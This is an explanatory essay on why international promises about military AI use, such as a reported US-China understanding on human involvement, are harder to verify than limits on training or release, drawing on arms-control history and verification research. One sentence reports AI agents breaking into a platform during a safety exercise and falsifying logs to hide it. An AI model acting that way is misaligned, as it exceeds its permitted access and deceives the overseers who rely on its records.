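# Why promises about AI use are harder to verify than limits on training or release

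## What states promise about AI, and what it means to check a promise

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) can restrict which systems a state builds, which it releases to the public, or how it uses the ones it has. Verification is any process by which one party judges whether another is keeping the agreement. Restrictions on use are considered the hardest to verify, yet the newest understanding between the two leading AI powers is a restriction on use. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached it in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and it concerns the role humans must play in military decisions.

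### The Shenzhen understanding

Most of what the public knows about Trump and Xi's promise on military AI comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who spoke to CNBC on 20 November. (Bessent said "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) He gave three versions of the promise, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". In the last, both sides agree that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human.

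A promise that humans will take part in every military decision AI makes is different from a promise that a human will take part in launching a major operation. The first would rule out a ship's gun whose software identifies an incoming missile and shoots it down before any sailor could react. The second would allow that gun, as well as a campaign in which a general approves the start and software chooses every target after that. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published by the Czech news site Centrum.cz, raises the same problem, asking whether approval of a whole operation would be enough or a commander must confirm each strike. Washington has not answered. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

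The Chinese account is vaguer and does not mention military decisions. According to the state news agency Xinhua, as relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration on the same day, but according to Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, it covered four subjects: United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials in international courts, and the old statement that nobody can win a nuclear war.

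So the evidence for the understanding is an American official's spoken description, plus a Chinese sentence that is compatible with it. Xi may still have agreed to everything Bessent claimed, since leaders do settle things orally. But a government that wanted to accuse the other of a breach would have no text to cite, and would first have to argue about what the promise was.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Bessent's wording would probably allow a human to approve every recommendation this way.

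### Training, release and use

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, the developer runs the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the weights a little at each step to improve the outputs. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Both consist of arithmetic on the same specialised chips. People in the field count this arithmetic in FLOP, single operations such as one multiplication, and use "compute" to mean both the arithmetic and the chips.

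Training a model takes far more computation than answering a question with it, as a rough calculation shows. Nvidia's H200, which Bessent named as the most advanced Nvidia processor that China can buy under US licence, is rated at about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need over 300 years for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would need twelve days. Real runs would take longer, because they fall well short of the rated speed. If the finished model uses a trillion weights, with two operations per weight for each word fragment it produces, an answer of a thousand fragments takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, or two seconds on one chip. The training run takes as much computation as about five billion such answers.

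A *training limit* is a promise not to train a model above a stated amount of computation, or at least not to do so undeclared. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced one. The closest existing law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires developers to notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. That rule binds companies, and the Commission has legal powers over them that no state has over a rival. Between the United States and China, the current proposal is looser. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, argued for "pacing", a deliberate slowing of development. He thinks democracies can slow down by no more than the length of their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how long a lead would be enough and getting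 no clear answer from any of them. This kind of pacing has no specified compute limit, so for now a rival has nothing to measure.

A *release limit* is a promise not to publish a model's weights, or not to offer the model to the public at all. Once a model's weights are published, making it an *open-weights* model, anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware, and the developer cannot take it back. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill of this type, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to make a very large model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).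 A release limit would go further and have each side hold back a model that failed the tests.

A *use commitment* is a promise not to use AI for a stated purpose, or to use it only under stated conditions, such as human approval. The Shenzhen understanding is an example.

How well an outsider can check any of these promises depends partly on signatures. A signature is a trace of an activity that an outsider can observe and that distinguishes it from permitted activities. For example, an outsider can observe how much electricity a data centre draws, but can't use this to tell a forbidden job from a permitted one if both draw power in the same way. Large training runs leave traces in chips, buildings and power supply, and an open release is public by definition, but use happens inside closed networks on existing hardware.

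The other distinction is between declared hardware, the chips that a state has reported to the other party, and undeclared hardware, which is everything else. Checking the declared chips, however thoroughly, reveals nothing about the rest. A list of the chips on a state's own territory could also be incomplete, because its companies or agencies may use chips that sit in a third country and belong to somebody else. Chinese entities, for example, rent computing power in overseas data centres, and The Straits Times reported in the same article that the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on these centres on 16 November.

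### Observing, judging, responding

People often call an agreement "unverifiable" when the problem lies elsewhere. Suppose one side's missile brigade fires. The other side's satellites observe the launch within minutes, but whether it broke the Shenzhen understanding depends on who or what gave the order, and on whether an officer who accepted a software recommendation in four seconds counts as a human involved. To judge compliance, a government needs evidence about the order and a rule that both sides have accepted. It then has to choose a response: a protest, a sanction, a matching breach, or nothing.

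Observing what a state does, finding that it broke a promise, and responding to the breach can fail independently. Everyone may see a violation without anyone acting on it, and a state may retaliate on suspicion without good evidence. When Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the three-way declaration, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), he was talking about response, not about whether the other signatories could see a breach. Similarly, a satellite photograph of a new data centre is an observation, and finding that someone trained a model above an agreed number of FLOP requires much more evidence.

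With that in mind, it is worth going through what Washington and Beijing have actually agreed, and asking what each item provides for checking.

The oldest of these promises is the nuclear statement of November 2024, in which Joe Biden, then US president, and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers a much wider range of operations, according to Centrum.cz. The nuclear promise is narrow and fairly clear by comparison because it concerns one kind of decision, which would come up very rarely and at the top of the chain of command. It came with no public provision for checking, so each side has to rely on the other's word.

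Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy observed in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). The two governments instead published parallel texts, both printed in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. China's State Council announced the same dialogue and channel, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI" and set the next exchange for November. Unlike the Shenzhen understanding, this one exists in writing on both sides.

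The two texts share a promise to talk. Neither limits training, release or use, so the only things to verify are whether the meetings take place and whether somebody answers the phone. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for a call and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

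The channel would need more support even to work as a warning line, let alone as a means of checking. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a warning line would require domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents to their own government, a threshold that both governments accept for passing a report on, and probably technical staff assigned to the job. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself on computers) breaking into websites in either country. In a recent precedent, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it.

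All of this depends on self-reporting. The receiving government learns only what the sending government knows and chooses to pass on, and the falsified logs suggest that the sender may know less than it thinks. Speaking to VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, divided possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A warning line makes sense for accidents, since both sides want them contained. No government would report its own deliberate attack, and it is just as unlikely to report that it let software launch an operation it had promised to keep under human command. A government could use the channel to ask about a suspected breach of a use commitment, or to accuse the other side of one, but the channel could not supply the evidence.

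Newer developments don't change this much. In Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Military contacts have grown too. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November about crisis communications, and that a maritime working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November about unsafe encounters between the two forces. AI was not among the reported subjects, although officers who already discuss what counts as an unsafe encounter seem like reasonable people to ask what counts as a major operation. Trump and Xi were due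 to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A test for "weak by nature"

So far, states have made a commitment on AI use with no agreed text and no means of checking compliance. This could mean that such a promise is *weak by nature* or that it is *only harder to check*. A promise is weak by nature if no arrangement acceptable to both sides would show compliance in time. It is only harder to check if such an arrangement exists but costs more than the alternatives, or if nobody has built it yet.

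The two claims need different kinds of evidence. One workable arrangement, described in enough detail, is enough to refute "weak by nature". The failure of a particular arrangement doesn't establish the claim, because somebody may design a better one. Defending it requires a general reason why every arrangement must fail, for example that the access needed to prove compliance would also expose secrets.

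It is more useful to say that a state "could accept" an arrangement if granting the required access would harm it less than the promise would benefit it. This definition allows for political change but still rules out schemes that would open an army's command networks to its main rival. If "could accept" meant "would sign this winter", almost any promise about AI would fail the test, including limits on training, so the test would not distinguish between promises. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship can bear. In that short-term sense, he is probably right.

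"In time" means early enough for the other side to respond before the violator benefits, and how early that is varies by promise. "Show compliance" means that an honest state must be able to clear itself, which is hard for a use commitment because the state has to demonstrate that something did not happen.

We can learn little by applying this test to the Shenzhen understanding as it stands, because the parties have not defined its terms. No arrangement can show compliance with such a promise, but the same would be true of a training limit that named no number. Governments can fix this drafting fault. The interesting question is whether, once both sides had published a text defining "major operation" and "involved", either could tell if the other was keeping the promise.

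There are three views of promises about AI use. The first is that they are inherently weak, because an outsider cannot tell forbidden use from permitted use without more access than any military would grant. The second is that they are harder to check than limits on training or release, but that technical tools and negotiated access could close much of the gap. The third is that they can hold with little checking if neither side gains much by breaking them. Someone who holds this view can accept the problems of closed networks and missing signatures and still expect both governments to keep a human in the decision, because neither wants a machine to start a war on its behalf.

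## The view that promises about use are weak by nature

The best case that use commitments are weak by nature has three premises.

1. A use commitment forbids a purpose. The same computation can serve a permitted purpose and a forbidden one, so the difference between keeping the promise and breaking it may not exist anywhere in the machine.
2. The hardware and the model are already there. A state that breaks its promise doesn't have to build, buy or train anything, so a rival has no preparations to notice.
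3. Any inspection close enough to reveal the purpose also exposes military and commercial secrets, so no state will allow it.

If an AI system behaves the same whether a state keeps or breaks its promise, and breaking it requires building nothing new, a rival watching from outside sees no difference. If no state will open its code and command posts to inspection, the rival can't check from inside either. It would follow that no arrangement acceptable to both sides could show compliance in time.

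### Purpose and computation

Suppose a model finds lorries in satellite photographs. A transport ministry uses it to count traffic on a mountain road, and an army uses it to pick artillery targets. If both run the same weights on the same photograph, they get the same list of coordinates. A complete recording of the chip's activity would look identical in the two cases, because the uses differ only in who reads the list and what they do next.

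A training limit avoids this problem because it doesn't mention purpose. Whether a run took more than 10^26 FLOP depends on how much computation the chips did, not on what the developer intended.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager also argue, in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (*AI & Society*, 2024), that a regime that tries to sort acceptable from unacceptable behaviour finely is more likely to detect violations too late. Inspectors will find it harder to decide which uses of computing power are acceptable than to enforce a ban on everything above a stated size. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same worry in the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, an American plan for the international control of atomic energy. Its drafters expected arguments over which uses of nuclear science were acceptable, and thought these would doom any regime that relied on the distinction.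 They proposed putting the dangerous parts of the technology under an international body instead.

The 2024 paper also raises a broader doubt, that the problems of verifying restrictions on AI development and use may have no technical solution. One reason is that running AI takes far less infrastructure than creating it, so the equipment and expertise can become widely dispersed, even on ordinary devices. Another is that a rival will only trust a monitoring device it can examine thoroughly, but this examination also helps anyone who wants to tamper with the device. Cyber weapons get most of their value from secrecy, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that listing a digital arsenal for inspectors would compromise it.

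The paper leaves open the possibility that cryptographic methods might ease some of these doubts. Its arguments also apply to limits on development, except the one about sorting acceptable from unacceptable uses. Only that argument supports the sceptic's view that use is harder to verify than training.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why rivals rarely limit their weapons. A state that wants to prove it isn't arming can let its rival inspect. With enough access, the rival would detect cheating at once and respond, so neither would need to trust the other. That leaves the question of why states don't grant this access.

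Their answer is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal has to give the inspecting state enough information to catch cheating, but not enough to gain a military advantage. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states can't make a deal.

Coe and Vaynman build this into a formal model, in which state B promises not to arm and state A watches. B can secretly try to arm at a cost k, and in each period the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. Let S be the surplus that the deal creates for the two sides together, compared with what they would get if it collapsed. Let G be what B gains by becoming armed, compared with what B would get after being caught and punished. The factor δ, slightly below one, discounts the future.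 A deal without inspectors is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the most B can lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

As an invented example, let S be 10, G be 30 and k be 1, and ignore discounting. If an attempt to arm succeeds one time in ten, the right side is 2 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so A needs only about an 11% chance of detecting a failed attempt. If it succeeds half the time, the right side is 14 and the left side can't exceed 10 even if A detects every failed attempt, so no amount of monitoring will hold B to the deal.

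Coe and Vaynman assume that λ is small, because arming normally takes many periods of effort. This assumption is less secure when the hardware and model already exist, since a state that has the chips, the weights and trained staff could get most of the benefit of a forbidden use on the first day. Under the inequality, however, a deal can survive with almost no detection if G is small, because there is little to gain from cheating. The view that promises can hold with little checking starts from this result.

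Inspectors raise τ, but they also change what each side could expect from a conflict, and this is where the trade-off enters the model. Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries:

- After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of its weapons programmes. They argue that it did so because it expected Washington to exploit the access in its attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and that it had nothing to hide.
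- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count.
- During the Cold War, most superpower agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. In the rare cases where both thought inspections would reveal little else, they accepted them.

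The last of these cuts against a blanket refusal. States do sometimes let inspectors in, and the theory predicts when.

The sceptic can argue that the trade-off is even worse for AI use than for weapons. Coe and Vaynman assume that enough access to a state's territory will reveal whether it is arming. In the lorry example, access to the data centre would reveal nothing about the purpose. An inspector would have to read the orders, or sit in the command post and watch what officers did with the coordinates. That takes more access than counting missiles, and each step exposes more secrets.

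### Missile silos and fermenters

Some technologies make this trade-off much milder than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the variation with two variables.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military applications of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on how they look, whether they are developed differently, where and how states deploy them, and how fast a state could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, verifiers need more access.

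*Integration* is how widely and deeply a technology is embedded in a state's armed forces and economy. It rises when the technology is cheap and useful for many tasks. When integration is high, each inspection exposes more things that the agreement doesn't cover.

The history of long-range missiles shows how much it matters whether military and civilian versions of a technology can be told apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while civilian rockets were larger and flew from well-known space centres. American analysts could tell them apart in satellite images, so the United States stopped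 demanding inspections and the two sides agreed on limits. Integration was low throughout, because these rockets had only a few uses.

Biotechnology is the opposite case. The dangerous agents are microscopic, and many have peaceful uses. Since the molecular biology revolution, the industry has spread through medicine, food and farming. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it is full of trade secrets. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, but Vaynman and Volpe consider its verification problems a serious flaw.

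They call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". Of the 24 weapon technologies they studied, five have been in it at some point: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since 1970, space technology. Apart from the biological weapons ban, no agreement to limit any of them emerged. Neither condition has this effect alone. Nuclear fuel plants are hard to tell from bomb factories, but nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors at a power station learn little about the rest of a country's army, and non-nuclear states accepted intrusive inspections.

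Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any signs of their end use hidden in opaque code, and they expect states to refuse access to that code because AI will be built into so much else. This is a forecast in their conclusion, since AI is not one of the 24 technologies they classified. They also excluded technologies that only enable or enhance other weapons, as much military AI does.

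They also treat AI as a single technology. Governments might make promises about different activities, which don't all belong in the same place in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme. The ratings below extend that scheme and are not Vaynman and Volpe's findings.

| Activity | Distinguishability | Integration | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Fairly high, if the limit is a quantity | High: the same chips do commercial and military work | Tanks and combat aircraft in Europe, which inspectors counted under limits on time and place |
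| Public release of a model | High: publication shows itself | High, but it hardly matters, because checkers need no access | Interwar warships, which intelligence services monitored without inspectors |
| Use for a forbidden purpose | Low for most purposes | High | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology |

The rating for training depends on how the promise is worded. Training rates well because negotiators can write the limit as a number. If the limit banned only military models, inspectors would have to identify a model's purpose, and training would be in the bottom row with use.

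Emery-Xu and colleagues, discussing the 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit, observe that states generally find it harder to monitor the development of a weapon than its deployment. A state can hide design work in a laboratory more easily than it can hide a fleet at sea. With AI the order is reversed, because development occupies large buildings full of chips, while deployment can be a matter of starting a program.

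### Computation as a stand-in

Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), they say that governments should ideally restrict dangerous AI development and deployment, but they chose to examine limits on the size of training runs instead.

Their main reason is that nobody understands the dangers well enough to write a rule against "dangerous" AI that inspectors could apply. For now, the size of a training run is a rough indicator of danger, so inspectors could check a limit on FLOP instead of judging danger directly. Cutting-edge chips are also convenient to track, because AI development requires them and fewer than 20 factories make them.

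Scher and Thiergart expect the amount of computation used in training to become a worse measure of a model's danger. Better algorithms will let developers train dangerous models with less computation. Further work on a finished model, or running it for longer, can create dangers without a new training run. Some large runs may be safe. A state could also comply fully with a training limit and still use its existing models however it liked.

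MIRI's researchers give the sceptic less support than it first appears. They found quantities easier to check than purposes, but they chose their goals partly because those looked feasible to verify, and they did not try to show that checking purposes is impossible. They are fairly hopeful overall, concluding that with enough political will, physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

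Their report does give the sceptic some support. It describes a re-execution check, in which inspectors rerun a sample of logged jobs on trusted hardware to see whether the logs are true. This requires access to code, which, according to the report, governments may come to guard as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Inspectors could verify limits on training without reading any code. Engineers could restrict the connections between small groups of chips so that the groups can answer questions but can't train a large model together, and inspectors could check the wiring. But inspectors couldn't learn from the wiring what the answers were for.

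Scher and Thiergart also discuss inference. To monitor a model's use, inspectors must know about every copy of it. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a secure data centre and watching that building closely. This is an option for a model whose weights have never left the data centre, but it does not help with open weights or with a copy that an army has already installed on its own network.

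### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach. This complicates a natural reply to the sceptic, that monitoring will improve. Daley was writing about a proposed rule that the United States and China declare all large training runs to each other. His argument is more striking because training is supposed to be the easy case to verify.

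A rival can infer sensitive facts from data that seems harmless. A series of reports on chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. Analysts can combine this data with satellite images and figures on power consumption and hiring, and AI makes them better at it. They can also store the data and analyse it again in five years with better systems, so a cautious government has to consider what its reports might eventually reveal.

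Daley describes a loop in which the inspected government, fearing these inferences, restricts the data it provides, which leaves the other side less sure about compliance. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the inspected government more fearful. Better analysis can speed up the loop by making each piece of data more revealing.

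His historical example is the test ban negotiation of 1963. Scientists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake using instruments alone, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to tolerate, not seismological findings. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

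The example shows that politics sets the standard of proof. It doesn't show the new part of Daley's claim, that better instruments made agreement harder, and he has no case of a complete loop. The effect could also run in the other direction, since a government that could detect violations from satellite images alone might ask for fewer inspections, as Washington did once the silos appeared. Which effect dominates probably depends on whether the better monitoring works from outside or needs the other side's data.

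Daley proposes a partial remedy, filterability. The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He calls it conjecture whether this can work for large AI data centres against a hostile government. The evidence to separate out for training is a number, but for a use commitment someone must first specify what data would show the purpose.

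### Which uses the argument covers

The phrase "by nature" commits the sceptic to a claim about every use, and the premises don't all stretch that far.

The argument from purpose is correct about chips. When a prohibited use and a permitted one involve the same computation, measurements of that computation alone won't tell them apart. But there can be evidence outside the machine, in orders, staff, connections to weapons and effects on the world, and some uses leave much more of it than others. If a state promised not to use AI to attack its rival's power grid, the rival would notice a blackout without inspecting a data centre, although it might struggle to prove who caused it.

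Vaynman and Volpe recommend something close to this for technologies in the dead zone. They suggest that states manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities, and watch for the effects of actions. This is awkward for the sceptic, because Vaynman and Volpe devised the scheme that rates AI use so badly, yet their own recommendation leans towards promises about conduct. They admit that a state can then respond only after the damage is done. The sceptic's argument therefore works only if the effects of a forbidden use always appear too late for a useful response, or never appear at all. That is true of some uses, such as a surprise attack that disables the victim's forces, but not of a slow campaign of small violations.

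The premise that nothing new has to be built is true of small jobs. At two seconds for each thousand-token answer, one H200 chip could write a day's assessments of 10,000 proposed targets in less than six hours. Writing a daily report on each of a billion people would take about 23,000 chips running continuously. A state with large data centres might already own that many, but it would have to take them off other work. Uses that need new drones, sensors or links to weapons also require the state to build something, even if it already has the software.

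Inspection exposes more secrets when a technology is closely integrated with other systems, but states can change the degree of integration. Rockets became easier to distinguish when the superpowers put them in silos, and satellites became harder to inspect as armies came to depend on them. A government could run a restricted function on separate machines with separate staff, so that an inspector would see less of everything else. This would be less convenient, and its rival would still wonder about undeclared hardware. Politics also affects how much checking a state demands. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals into arms control, sometimes with light monitoring and sometimes with intensive verification. If so, states can reach an agreement on a technology that they could not have agreed on a decade earlier, even if the technology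 is the same.

The sceptic's case is strongest for promises like the Shenzhen understanding. The software that recommends a strike does the same computation whether or not an officer reads the recommendation, so an army that already uses it with human approval could automate strikes by removing that step. The evidence of approval is in command networks, which are among the last things Washington or Beijing would show the other. Observing the strikes doesn't help much either, because a missile looks the same from the ground whether a person or a program ordered it.

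## The view that promises about use are only harder to check

People who think commitments about AI use are only harder to check accept that many uses have no signature, but argue that governments can agree to install equipment that produces one. European law does something similar for lorries. Nobody at the roadside can tell how long a driver has been at the wheel, so most heavy lorries must carry a tachograph, a sealed device that records driving time for inspectors to read afterwards.

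The idea has support in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on Tsinghua University's website, Dong argues that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what actions it took. Cryptography could then prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. Scientific advisers to the UN list similar measures in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025): audit trails that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what developers did, and protection for whistleblowers. They add that developers' reports about themselves can't replace outside checks.

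### Why cooperation does more than satellites

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument. The Oxford-led paper distinguishes unilateral verification, which a state does alone with satellites and spies, from cooperative verification, in which the inspected state helps to prove its own compliance.

People who hold this view expect unilateral verification to do little for rules on AI, because the same chips can do almost any job. A satellite image shows the rough size of a data centre, and a spy may learn which chips are inside, but neither fact reveals what the chips calculated. Spies sometimes find that out too, but the other side may later improve its security, and nothing guarantees that both sides get equally good information. A government that learns of a breach from a secret source may also have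 to keep quiet to protect the source.

Cooperation helps because chips are physical objects. Inspectors can count them and install monitoring equipment around them, whereas people can copy data and algorithms without leaving a trace. The supply of chips is also finite, so each one accounted for leaves fewer available for cheating. If a state owns 100,000 chips and the equipment accounts for all the working time of 97,000, at most 3,000 are available for forbidden work. This limit holds only if the total is right, and a secret chip factory would make it wrong.

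To protect secrets, the equipment would store a sealed fingerprint of each job, and a data centre that both states guard would later check the job against the rules and release only the result. Harack and colleagues criticise earlier writers, including Vaynman and Volpe, for calling AI verification politically infeasible without considering techniques of this kind. The criticism is fair, because Vaynman and Volpe's forecast assumes that inspectors would have to read the code, and integration matters much less if only a jointly guarded machine reads it. But nobody has yet built such a data centre for two rival states, so both the forecast and Harack and colleagues' design remain untested.

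### Four assumptions and six ratings

Harack and colleagues want their conclusions to survive bad luck, so they assume that:

- developers can train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors can't watch only the giant ones;
- algorithms improve quickly, so the same chips can produce far more capable models;
- armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work;
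- treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

The last two assumptions make the argument relevant to promises like the Shenzhen understanding, because a scheme that worked only for commercial chatbots would not address the sceptic's main examples.

Under these assumptions, they rate six example agreements by how well states could verify them.

| Example agreement | If states implemented it today | After five years of serious effort |
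|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

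These are expert judgments, which the group itself calls approximate, and the five years begin only when governments start working. The row on data centres matters most here because it moves from "No" to "Yes", as we would expect if promises about use were only harder to check. It covers both training and inference, but it rates rules about computation, and a use commitment is a rule about purpose.

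### How much of "use" the rating covers

In their chapter on deployment, Harack and colleagues say that regulating deployment is generally harder than regulating development, for four reasons. People use models in many places, contexts and kinds of equipment. Checking use exposes more private and military information than checking training does. A small amount of use may be enough to do something dangerous, such as designing a biological weapon, so inspectors would have to examine a large share of all use. And most existing techniques for proving that a model produced a given output take many times longer than producing it.

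They also concede the sceptic's point about purpose. A model that looks for weaknesses in a computer system may give the same answer to a security tester and to a criminal. They leave out agreements solely about intentions, which produce nothing to observe. They put more emphasis on controlling which models exist than on what people do with them.

The rules on inference that they do think states could check concern things a computer can record: which model ran, how much computation it used, what subjects the questions and answers covered, and which users could ask sensitive questions. A promise not to use AI to design chemical weapons, for example, fits this form well, because the chemistry appears in the answers. A promise not to use the lorry-finding model for artillery fits it badly, though a rule on users would help a little. The state could show that no artillery unit has an account,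 so to cheat it would need somebody at the transport ministry to pass the coordinates on. That is easy for one strike but harder to hide for thousands, because more people would know.

Checking every job would take too much computation, so the group suggests that the verifying state check a random sample, chosen after the other side has sealed its records. Sampling is better at catching repeated violations than isolated ones. If inspectors check one job in a thousand, they have about a 1% chance of catching at least one of ten forbidden jobs, but will almost certainly catch at least one of ten thousand.

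*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, also has a problem with scale. To keep smaller activities private, it covers only computing that occupies thousands of chips for several months. That includes training a leading model and offering it to millions of people, but not the single chip that could write assessments of 10,000 targets in an afternoon. Even if every proposal in the paper worked, a small military system could run below the threshold.

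### From goals to checkable claims

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve American, Chinese and other researchers. The researchers start from the problem that governments agree on goals, but inspectors can only check claims. They examine how to turn goals into concrete claims and discuss three complementary ways to verify them: oversight, proof and infrastructure.

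The Shenzhen promise shows how much work the conversion takes. "Humans must be involved in major military operations" is a goal. An army could break it down into narrower claims, for example that its targeting software cannot send a launch order without a code held by a named officer, that the system records the time of every approval, and that nobody has altered the records. Inspectors could test each claim. Interviews with the officers would be a form of oversight, sealed records a form of proof, and a monitored connection between the software and the launch system a form of infrastructure.

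Baker and colleagues give a fuller list of six verification layers. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use attached devices that intercept data between chips or measure things like power draw. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. They hope each layer could verify compliance by itself, so that a cheat would have to defeat all six.

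They also warn that a technical rule can be followed while the policy behind it fails. Here the named officer could enter the code four seconds after each recommendation, and every claim would still be true. Governments could add a minimum review time or require the officer to look at other evidence, but these are proxies for judgment. The narrower claims would still be worth having because they would rule out launches with no officer at all, which the promise alone can't do.

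### Inspectors at the missile factory

Harack and colleagues point to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 as a sign that rivals might accept such equipment. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles. Until then, each side had verified nuclear arms agreements on its own. The Soviet Union had refused the inspections that the United States wanted for a missile freeze in 1964, but under the treaty it let American inspectors into its missile bases and let them watch the gates of a missile factory.

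The negotiators made this tolerable by limiting what inspectors could see. Harack and colleagues mention weighing objects, measuring them from the outside and covering sensitive parts. They expect data centres to be easier, since an inspector relying on human senses would see the layout, the machines and the cables, which are what the inspector came to see. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, told the Senate in 1988 that 100 percent verification did not exist, but that the treaty's successive layers of procedures were good enough.

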